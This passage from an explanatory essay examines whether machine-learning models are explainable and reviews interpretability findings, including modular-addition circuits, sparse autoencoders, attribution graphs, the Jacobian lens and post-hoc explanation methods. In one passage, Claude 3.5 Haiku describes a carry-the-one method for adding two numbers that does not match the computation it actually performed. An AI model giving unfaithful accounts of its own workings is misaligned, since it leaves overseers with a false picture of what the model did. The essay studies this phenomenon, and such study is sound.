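Páez objects to the two causal accounts on the grounds that a network is a mathematical function, so talk of signals passing between its units is only an analogy. The chips that run it do have causes and effects, but he thinks nobody could match these to the network's operations. This seems too pessimistic, since engineers design chips so that particular voltages represent particular digits. But the mathematical side deserves more attention, and *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* notes that most philosophical accounts leave it out. Mathematicians distinguish between checking a result and seeing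 why it holds. For example, adding up 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 shows that the total is 4², while arranging the same numbers as L-shaped borders around a growing square shows why the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Working through a network's arithmetic is like adding up the numbers, and it doesn't settle whether every network also has an explanation like the square.

Páez also points out that all four accounts explain single events, such as one grade for one mammogram, and a whole model isn't an event. This matters to an expert who wants rules for new inputs. Simpler stand-in models could describe the whole model, but Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and so make the original unnecessary. However, two descriptions of the same function can differ in how hard they are to read, as the million-rule tree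 and its one-line equivalent show, so an explanation could equal the model and still be easier to read.

Páez proposes replacing "explainable" with "understandable". He treats understanding as a practical success, such as being able to say what would have happened in a different case, or to repair, improve or exploit a system. As in Nyrup and Robinson's account, whether a model qualifies depends on what the person wants to do with it. Someone can understand a network well enough for one job even if it uses some features that nobody can name.

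On a fifth account of explanation, from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few reusable patterns of argument. In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya uses this account to argue against Erasmus and colleagues that each trained network needs its own enormous derivation, so the derivations unify very little. Erasmus and Brunet reply that interpretation methods can supply the unification, and that a derivation can explain something even if it unifies less than Newton's mechanics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that both sides are partly right. Some networks learn a simple structure that works across their whole domain, while others are closer to a pile of unrelated claims that each fit their own piece of data. On this view, we can tell whether a particular network has a unifying explanation only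 by examining it, not from the definition of a neural network.

### How a network learned and what it learned

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish "prediction opacity", which is not knowing which real-world patterns a network has encoded, from "learning opacity", which is not understanding how its weights changed in training. According to a related argument in the philosophy of science, opacity about what a network has learned is independent of opacity about how it learns, because researchers can investigate them with separate sets of variables, one describing the network and the other describing the data.

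In one experiment, researchers trained networks to classify an artificial pattern of points on a sphere and tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and the correct answer. The layers first gained information about the answer, then lost information about the input. Later work found that this result depends on the type of unit in the network, but what the points represented made no difference.

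In the other experiment, physicists trained networks to recognise simulated particle collisions that had produced a hypothetical new particle. They then adjusted the data so that one physical quantity no longer carried any information, and measured how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, removing the reconstructed mass left the network unable to tell the collisions apart. For another, the network could still partly distinguish them until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off. The physicists learned what information the networks used without looking at how the weights had changed.

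This shows that researchers can make progress on one question while ignoring the other, but not that the answers are independent. For example, a thermometer measures the temperature of a gas and a different instrument measures how fast its molecules move, yet the temperature of a simple gas is just a measure of the average energy of that motion. Similarly, the parameters and the data might together determine what a network has learned, even if nobody currently works it out that way.

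The physicists also succeeded because mass and angle were already terms in physics. Networks sometimes learn such quantities without being given them. In another simulated study of collisions, a deep network that received only basic measurements did better than simpler methods with the same inputs. Adding the composite quantities that physicists had devised improved it only modestly, so its developers inferred that it had already learned the information they contained.

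What a network has found is harder to name when the phenomenon is new, especially if the training data has no labels. Scientists might then have a successful prediction but no concepts for explaining it. Michael Faraday's idea of magnetic lines of force took about two decades to develop fully. A similar delay in explaining a network would be a serious problem for a scientist or a hospital, but it wouldn't make the network unexplainable in principle.

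Stein and Raidl argue that the process of learning is opaque because training behaves like the complex systems that natural scientists study. One source of complexity is feedback. Leaving out some details, training changes each weight by the formula

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × gᵢ(w)

Here ε sets the size of the step, and gᵢ(w) is how steeply the error rises as wᵢ rises. The value of gᵢ generally depends on all the other weights. Changing one weight therefore affects how the others change at the next step, which in turn affects the first weight.

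Training is also sensitive to the starting weights and the training data. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which changing the distribution of the random starting weights determined whether training worked at all. They also describe an experiment in which altering a single training image, too slightly to see, changed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity with an equation that biologists use for population sizes:

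xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Suppose a rule repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, x is about 0.53 if it started at 0.51, and about 0.996 if it started at 0.52. The rule is short, but hardly anyone could predict these results without doing the calculation. Similarly, machine-learning researchers have the training program, the data and every intermediate value, but they often can't anticipate even roughly how training from a different starting point would turn out.

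Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing feedback or sensitivity would change how networks learn. They make a good case that full access isn't enough for understanding, but sensitivity alone doesn't make training opaque. In the pneumonia example, replacing one training patient completely changed the model, and a reader can follow every step of the change. Training becomes hard to follow when there are billions of such steps, so this opacity is shallow. People's understanding could also improve while the sensitivity remains. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for coarser descriptions of training, as scientists do for other complex systems.

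Their argument is about how the weights got their values, so it doesn't settle whether anyone can read rules off the finished network.

### The argument from expert systems

A more direct argument for strict unexplainability concerns large language models (LLMs). Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, compares them with expert systems, a type of program popular in the 1980s. To build one, engineers interviewed doctors or other specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules for a computer to apply. Expert systems worked in some narrow areas but failed as a general approach to artificial intelligence.

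Cheng's argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Assume that an LLM can be fully explained.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. But expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the LLM can do, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the abilities LLMs have and expert systems lack are exactly the ones that nobody can write as rules.

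The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In step 3, the term covers any set of readable rules, including sets that nobody has written. The evidence for step 4 is about programs that engineers built by interviewing people. Even if all of those programs were weaker than an LLM, a set of rules that nobody has written might not be.

Some sets of rules are exactly as capable as the LLM. Suppose the LLM accepts texts of up to 1,000 fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible texts has about 4,700 digits. A table could list each text with the probabilities that the LLM assigns to the next fragment. Each line is an if-then rule that anyone could read, so by step 3 the table counts as an expert system. The table gives the same probabilities as the LLM for every text, so it isn't weaker, and step 4 is false.

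If Cheng replies that nobody can read a table of that size, then "human-readable" means short enough for a human to read, and the argument is about shallow unexplainability. Cheng accepts this at one point, when discussing Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* whose cuts depend on the angle of his wrist, the wear on his blade, the gaps between the bones and much else. Cheng says that "a sufficiently thick manual" could describe his skill in theory, though not in practice. Later in the paper, however, Cheng says that such knowledge is impossible to write down in principle, because the variables are continuous and each depends on all the others, while rules are discrete.

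Neither property prevents anyone from writing rules. The network with two hidden units takes continuous measurements of age and breathing rate, and four if-then rules reproduce it exactly because each rule can contain a formula. Within a rule, the effect of one measurement can depend on another, as the effect of weight depends on height in body mass index. An LLM also runs on a digital computer, which stores every number with a limited number of digits, so its values are not strictly continuous. Those of Cook Ding's muscles may be, but the argument is meant to apply to LLMs.

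The history of expert systems shows the limits of rule sets that engineers wrote by interviewing experts. Twenty engineers who each wrote ten rules a day, 250 days a year, for ten years would produce 500,000 rules, about half as many as the million-rule tree has. They would also capture only the rules that experts could put into words. Cheng cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", which would explain why interviews missed so much. A random forest can learn just as many rules from patient records without interviews, so these limits don't apply to rules in general.

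A weaker version of Cheng's conclusion is more plausible. If a few thousand rules in ordinary expert language could do what LLMs do, decades of work on expert systems would probably have come closer to finding them. That failure is some evidence that there are no short rules in the terms experts already had. It is not evidence about longer lists of rules, or about terms that people might learn by studying trained networks. Some of an LLM's useful abilities might also have short rules even if the whole model doesn't, so it doesn't follow that everything valuable about the model is unexplainable.

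Cheng also argues that no machine could find the rules for us, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents an LLM from fully explaining itself, and a larger model that explained it would need explaining in turn. But Gödel's theorem is about what certain formal systems can prove. It doesn't stop a system from containing a complete description of itself, and some short programs print their own code in full.

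The regress is a problem only if we have to understand whatever found the rules before we can use them. Someone told that 8,051 is 83 × 97 can check it by multiplying, without knowing what method produced the factors. Rules for an image network are harder to check, because nobody can try every image. But a radiologist could apply a proposed rule to a thousand new X-rays and count how often it gives the same label as the network.

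## What has been read out of trained networks

Interpretability research can supply the proposed rules for such a radiologist to check. It can also show that a network was never strictly unexplainable, if researchers can state how it sorts its inputs in terms that people can learn to use. A failed search for such a description is much weaker evidence, because a better search might succeed.

### Addition on a circle

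The most complete success so far is with a small network that adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112, then subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

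The main network was a one-layer transformer. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, combine ordinary hidden units with a step called attention, which moves information between positions in the input. This one had 512 hidden units. It received the numbers as 113 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 50 comes after 49.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network arranges the numbers around circles. On a clock with 113 positions, moving forward 100 steps and then 50 ends at 37, because a full turn makes no difference. The network uses five such circles, each with its own frequency k, which is the number of steps between one number and the next. The number a therefore sits at an angle of 2πka/113, where 2π is a full turn. The middle of the network works out the position of a + b with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y)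 = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Leaving out a weight for each frequency, it then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The network outputs the answer with the highest score. For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns, every cosine has its maximum value of 1, and the total is 5. For a wrong answer, a + b − c is not a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime, multiplying by k can't make it a multiple of 113, so every cosine is below 1.

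On paper, one frequency would be enough, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14 alone, the answer 45 to 100 + 50 scores 0.998, because 45 is 8 away from the correct answer and 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. The other frequencies separate the two answers (values are rounded):

| Answer to 100 + 50 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
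| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

If the weights are equal, no wrong answer scores more than 2.59. The last step is also easy for a network to carry out. Writing w for 2πk/113, we have

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

For each answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the network can store as parameters. The score is therefore a weighted sum of ten values, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

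### Checking the account

If this account is right, the weights that connect the hidden units to the answers should contain only ten patterns. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the weights from these ten patterns, and the remainder was less than 0.55 per cent of the whole. The scoring formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores across all 1.4 million combinations of two inputs and an answer. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's value.

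A formula can fit well by coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Replacing the values of those 433 units with the values from the formulas did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made its error much larger, while removing everything except those frequencies cut the error by 70 per cent. When they deleted only the ten patterns from the hidden layer's values, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

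They also used the formula to track the network's training. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low until about 10,000. By measuring how much it relied on the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that it had been building the circular method for most of that time, which the test accuracy alone would not have shown. They still couldn't use the measurements to predict when the accuracy would jump.

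The account is incomplete, since 79 units don't fit it closely, and it took a lot of manual work on a very simple task. More importantly, this network was never a good candidate for strict unexplainability, because everyone knew from the start that it sorted pairs of numbers by their sum. The analysis gave a meaning to internal values that training had left undefined. This makes it hard to argue that such values must remain meaningless, but it doesn't show that every network's values have a meaning as neat as a position on a circle.

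### Another way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that very similar networks can learn different algorithms for addition modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. Another network, in which they held the attention constant, also put the numbers on circles but then took the midpoint between the two inputs.

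An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. The midpoint between 7 and 9, which also add up to 4, lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because the areas around the lines look like slices. Its score for an answer c on one circle is

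|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, makes the method weak for some pairs. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the method can't distinguish the pairs even though their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. It got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The Clock network got all of them right with three.

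When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75 per cent. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, which is why the deletions in Nanda and colleagues' study matter.

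Nobody could tell from correct answers alone whether a network was using the Clock or the Pizza, just as nobody could tell networks A and B apart by their X-ray labels. Some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither method and didn't arrange the numbers in circles. Even so, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different methods share a single, more abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circular features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some frequencies start training with an advantage by chance. Whichever description is best, a person can state either the Clock or the Pizza in a paragraph.

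### Splitting a layer into candidate features

The adding network was unusually easy to read because most of its units dealt with one frequency each. A network that stores more features than it has units, like the earlier one for fur, wheels and leaves, is readable only to someone who knows each feature's direction. To find these directions, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder.

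The autoencoder receives the values x of one layer. It calculates a strength aᵢ for each of its candidate features, usually as a weighted sum with negative results replaced by zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the layer's values. Training adjusts the weights and directions to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

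The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by λ. Because of the penalty, the autoencoder tends to use only a few features for each input, which is what "sparse" means here.

In the two-unit example, a picture of a wheel produces the values (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder could rebuild all the pictures from four directions that point up, down, left and right. The wheel would need a strength of 0.5 to the left and 0.87 upwards, or 1.37 in total. The leaves would also need 1.37, with the 0.87 pointing down, and fur would need 1. But an autoencoder with one direction each for fur, wheels and leaves needs a strength of only 1 for each picture, so the total penalty across the three pictures falls from 3.74λ to 3λ. Training therefore favours the directions that correspond to things in the pictures, although the names of those things aren't part of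 the training. Researchers usually name a feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The features are only candidates because the penalty favors a low total strength, and the features that achieve this may not be the ones the network uses. Suppose fur and wheels always appear together, perhaps because the pictures show toy dogs on wheels. Together they produce the values (0.5, 0.87). A single direction for "furry thing on wheels" can rebuild these values with a strength of 1, while separate directions need a total of 2. The autoencoder will then tend to find one feature, even if later layers use fur and wheels separately. The features found can also change with the number of candidate features and the value of λ, both of which researchers choose.

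Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results in practice. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind compared autoencoder features with a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of a layer's values. They trained the weighted sum directly to detect harmful requests. It worked better than the autoencoder features on new types of request, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The layer contained the information needed, but the autoencoders had not captured it well.

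### Tracing a sum through a language model

A list of features doesn't show how a network gets from one feature to another. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a method for tracing these steps, called attribution graphs. Its researchers first train sparse features to stand in for the hidden units of every layer. Then, for a single prompt, they hold the model's attention fixed, so that features affect later features through weighted sums. If a feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to that feature. The graph shows the active features, with arrows for the larger contributions. It also includes "error nodes" for whatever the sparse features fail to reproduce.

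One of these graphs showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at the same time, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate puts the sum in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

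The model's description was easy to understand, but it wasn't faithful. A language model learns to write such descriptions from texts in which people explain how they do arithmetic, and it need not do the arithmetic the same way. Both paths are easy to state once someone has found them. A model's account of its own methods is therefore poor evidence for or against strict unexplainability.

The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only part of what the model did. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so finding a general rule for addition requires comparing graphs for many sums and checking that the same features play the same role in each.

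### Words that a language model doesn't write

A newer method from Anthropic looks for concepts that a language model uses but doesn't put in its output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change to the values in one layer would affect the words that the model produces, both immediately and later in the text. They then average this effect over 1,000 texts. If h is the list of values in the layer, J is the average effect of these values on the last layer, and W contains the weights that turn the last layer into a score for each word, the lens calculates

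W × J × h

apart from a rescaling step. The result is a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words serve as a description of the layer. (The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the text nor the answer. They then swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the other values unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order as the calculation moved through the layers.

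On 50 questions with one unstated step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a harder test, the researchers used the same swap on different questions, so that replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

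The part of a layer that the lens can read never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the layer's values. The lens may still explain more than 10 per cent of the reasoning, because the readable part can affect the answer more than the rest does. In a further test with 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues found the model's representation of each unstated concept without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens could read, typically 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. That fell to 6 per cent when they prevented the remainder from affecting the readable part later in the network.

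Other abilities barely depend on the readable part. After the model had read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also represent the language in some way that the lens misses. Similarly, deleting the most active words from the middle layers reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero but hardly affected simple classification.

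Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article by a company that hosts AI models, applies the method to a small example on an open model, so the method isn't restricted to Anthropic's own models. But it is limited as a test for strict unexplainability, because the lens describes everything in words from the model's vocabulary. If a model used a property that no word describes, the lens might show a few loosely related words or nothing useful, but it couldn't show the property itself. The method provides good evidence that language models reason partly in terms that people already have, but it can't show whether they also use terms that people could never learn. Gurnee and colleagues did find, with sparse autoencoders, that much of what lies outside the readable part concerns syntax and bookkeeping. People have terms for many of these things, such as parts of speech, even if the lens doesn't display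 them.

### Teaching doctors what a network found

Image networks provide a more direct test, because researchers can check whether people can learn what the network learned. Networks that recognised a patient's sex from photographs of the retina looked like good candidates for strict unexplainability. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used such a network to look for differences that doctors could learn to see.

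They trained the network on 4,746 photographs, excluding eyes with visible disease so that it couldn't rely on illnesses more common in one sex. They mirrored the photographs of right eyes to make them look like left eyes. Then they studied heat maps and similar visualisations as a source of ideas, not as explanations, and wrote down 14 specific hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ.

Delavari and colleagues measured the 14 proposed differences in 100 new photographs and found nine statistically significant. They tested those nine in another 400 photographs, and five were significant again. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

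The second round of tests guards against false alarms. If each test has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a difference that isn't there, forty tests will produce two such findings on average. Delavari and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study, which compared about 40 measurements in a single set of photographs without correcting for the number of comparisons.

They then taught the five differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they did no better than chance or than a group of 31 people without medical expertise. After a brief session, the ophthalmologists improved significantly, with an effect size of 2.63, so the average improvement was more than two and a half times the typical spread in the results. The effect size doesn't measure how often they were right or show that they matched the best networks.

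Doctors can describe all five differences in terms they already use, but the discovery is more about eyes than about the network. The tests show that the differences exist in the photographs and that people can learn them. They don't show that the network used these differences, or only these. Researchers could check by editing the vessels in a photograph and seeing whether the network's answer changed, much as Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies. If the answer hardly changed, doctors would still have a useful rule for telling the sexes apart, but the network's rule would remain unknown.

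### Too many explanations

Even when researchers check an explanation against a network's internal values, a rival explanation may pass the same checks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

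There are several ways to build this function from simpler ones. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The methods always give the same results but take different intermediate steps, so a network that uses one isn't using the other.

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give all the right answers after everything else has been deleted. For each circuit, they then found an average of about 536 interpretations of its units as logical steps that fit the units' values.

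One unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The unit computes "or" if we count any value above 0.25 as "yes", but it computes "and" if we count only values above 0.75. Both descriptions fit every value the unit produces.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be running. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's units. Adding these to the circuit interpretations gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden units, most of them incompatible with one another.

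As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Networks that must perform many tasks with limited capacity might therefore be less ambiguous, but nobody has shown that the ambiguity disappears in large networks. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

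This network has tens of thousands of descriptions in usable terms, so it is not strictly unexplainable (a strictly unexplainable network has none). But the result weakens the evidence from the successes, because passing the usual checks doesn't show that an explanation is the only one or that it is faithful.

Stricter checks may help. A circuit that works on its own might be one of several that can do the same job, so researchers can also delete it and see whether the rest of the network still works. In a similar test, Nanda and colleagues removed the ten patterns and the network could no longer add, which rules out an unrelated mechanism elsewhere in that network doing the same job. Méloux and colleagues recommend more demanding criteria of this sort, including an account of why the parts left out of an explanation don't matter. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit didn't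 single out one explanation.

They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, any of the 45,000 explanations can be used to predict what the small network will output. But to know whether the network computes "or" on the way to its answer, we need a reason to prefer one explanation, and the standard checks don't provide it.

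## What each kind means for predicting and checking behaviour

Staff at a hospital that wants to use a model need to explain particular results, predict how the model will treat new patients, find faults before anyone relies on it, and correct them. They rarely need to know which of 45,000 explanations is the right one. How well they can do each of those four tasks depends on whether the model has too many rules to follow or no readable rules at all.

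### Explaining one output

If a model's rules are explicit, someone can trace a single case, as with the 5,000 comparisons in the 500-tree forest. A program can sometimes shorten such a trace while keeping it correct. For example, the twenty-question tree labels a patient "high risk" when at least eleven answers are yes. If a patient has fourteen yeses, any eleven of them guarantee the label whatever the other nine answers are, so those eleven are enough to explain it. There are 364 ways to choose the eleven, and each gives an equally correct explanation.

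A network without readable rules has no trace in medical terms that could be shortened, so people usually turn to post-hoc methods. For images, the most common is the heat map. The simplest type measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest effects. This can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose a score starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 for each level of a pixel's brightness until it reaches 1, where it stays. If the pixel's brightness is 200, making it slightly brighter changes nothing, so the map leaves it blank, even though making it black would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

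Some methods therefore start from a reference image and add up the effects of many small steps towards the real one. The pixel gets full credit for the score of 1 if the reference is black, but none if the reference brightness is 150. Neither answer is wrong, but a doctor who doesn't know the reference can't interpret the map. Grote (2023) notes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that critics also distrust heat maps because they easily fail sanity checks. One such check replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

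Another approach is to build a simpler stand-in model. A popular method called LIME creates variations of one patient's record, runs the original model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the variations closest to the patient most heavily. For the earlier network with two hidden units, a stand-in fitted closely around an 80-year-old who breathes 30 times a minute would be "high risk if age plus four times the breathing rate is over 180". This matches the network exactly for that patient and similar ones. For a 95-year-old who breathes 20 times a minute, the stand-in predicts "low risk", because 95 + 4 × 20 is 175, but the network applies a different formula to people who breathe slowly and outputs "high risk". A doctor who sees only the stand-in can't tell where it stops being accurate.

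Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have produced a different label. The network would label the 80-year-old low risk if she breathed 25 times a minute, or if she were 60. A doctor can change only her breathing rate, and slowing it might not make her any less ill. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that post-hoc explanations are often poor guides to action because they are not unique. They also call such explanations "insincere-by-design" because the explanations may not give the actual reasons for a decision.

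SHAP, which Shmatko and colleagues used on Delphi-2M, divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. It adds the patient's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and fills in the missing ones with values from other patients. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input joins. Suppose that half of all patients are over 70, half have low blood pressure, and neither makes the other more likely. Here are two invented models of the risk of dying:

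| Patient | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70 with low blood pressure | 40% | 40% |
| Only one of the two | 20% | 25% |
| Neither | 20% | 10% |

Models C and D both predict 25 per cent on average. For a patient over 70 with low blood pressure, adding her age raises model C's prediction by 5 points to 30 per cent, and then adding her blood pressure raises it by 10 points to 40. Reversing the order swaps these contributions. SHAP averages the two orders, so each input gets 7.5 points. In model D, each input adds 7.5 points in either order. The patient's doctor would see the same prediction and the same SHAP values from both models, even though low blood pressure matters only after 70 in model C and at every age in model D.

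### When an explanation rules anything out

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this problem into a general test. It represents what someone already knows about a model as a set F of functions the model might be. Learning the prediction for one patient rules out every function that gives a different prediction. An explanation also rules out the functions that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone.

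Günther and colleagues measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random labels. Take n random inputs x₁ to xₙ and toss a coin to give each a label σ of 1 or −1. The complexity is

Rₙ(F) = average of the largest value of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ))/n

where the largest value is over all functions f in F, and the average is over inputs and coin tosses. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because fixed outputs agree with coin tosses only by chance.

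If a doctor knows that the model is a weighted sum, an explanation that gives her the slope for each input (how fast the output changes with that input) lets her work out the whole model, and the complexity falls to 0. If she knows only that the model is differentiable (has a definite slope everywhere), the same explanation is not informative, because a differentiable function can match the reported slopes in a tiny area around the patient's values and do almost anything elsewhere. The slopes become informative again if she also knows limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its slopes change.

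SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers, such as the same temperature. A deep enough tree can put other patients in leaves so small that they contain none of those inputs. It can then fit any labels for those patients and still give her the same SHAP values.

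SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth because it rules out some trees that fit the labels of a sample. A patient's SHAP values add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If fitting the labels takes all of them, none are left for adjusting the tree's average to match the known one.

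The proof covers any fixed depth, including the million-rule tree's depth of 20. But it relies on samples of at least 2²⁰ inputs, and it doesn't show how much the complexity falls. An explanation can be informative in this sense without being useful to a doctor.

The negative results also have a narrow scope. An expert who has a network's parameters already knows exactly which function it is, so F contains one function and no explanation can be informative. A good explanation could still help her understand the network. The theorems are more relevant to patients and outside auditors, who have to rely on what the developer discloses. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee how simple or stable the model is, or state how far from a patient's data an explanation still holds. Without such additions, they find it hard to imagine that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of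 the European Union's AI Act, which provides a right to an explanation.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Anyone with a working model can find its output for a new patient by running it. It is harder to predict how the model will treat everyone of a certain type. If the rules are explicit, a computer can do this even when no person could, for example by searching all million endpoints of the clinical tree for rules about diabetics.

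The program can also prove limits on the forest's estimates, and people can rely on the proof without understanding the forest. For each tree, it finds the highest estimate that any non-diabetic patient under 40 could receive, then averages the 500 figures. If the result is 9 per cent, the forest can't give any such patient a higher estimate. The true maximum may be lower, because it may be impossible for one patient to get the highest estimate from every tree.

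Similar proofs are possible for neural networks if the property concerns their inputs. For example, if a patient is aged 40 to 60 and breathes 15 to 25 times a minute, then in the network with two hidden units, a is between −2 and 0 and r is between −1 and 1. So h₁ is at most 1, h₂ is 0, and the score is at most 1 + 0 − 3 = −2. The network therefore labels every such patient low risk.

For an image network, a calculation like this might prove that changing every pixel by up to two brightness levels never changes the label of a particular X-ray. It can't prove that the network labels every mass with an irregular edge as malignant unless someone first defines "irregular edge" in terms of pixels. This difficulty affects all image networks. If a network is strictly unexplainable, even perfect definitions of every radiological term wouldn't let anyone state the rule it follows.

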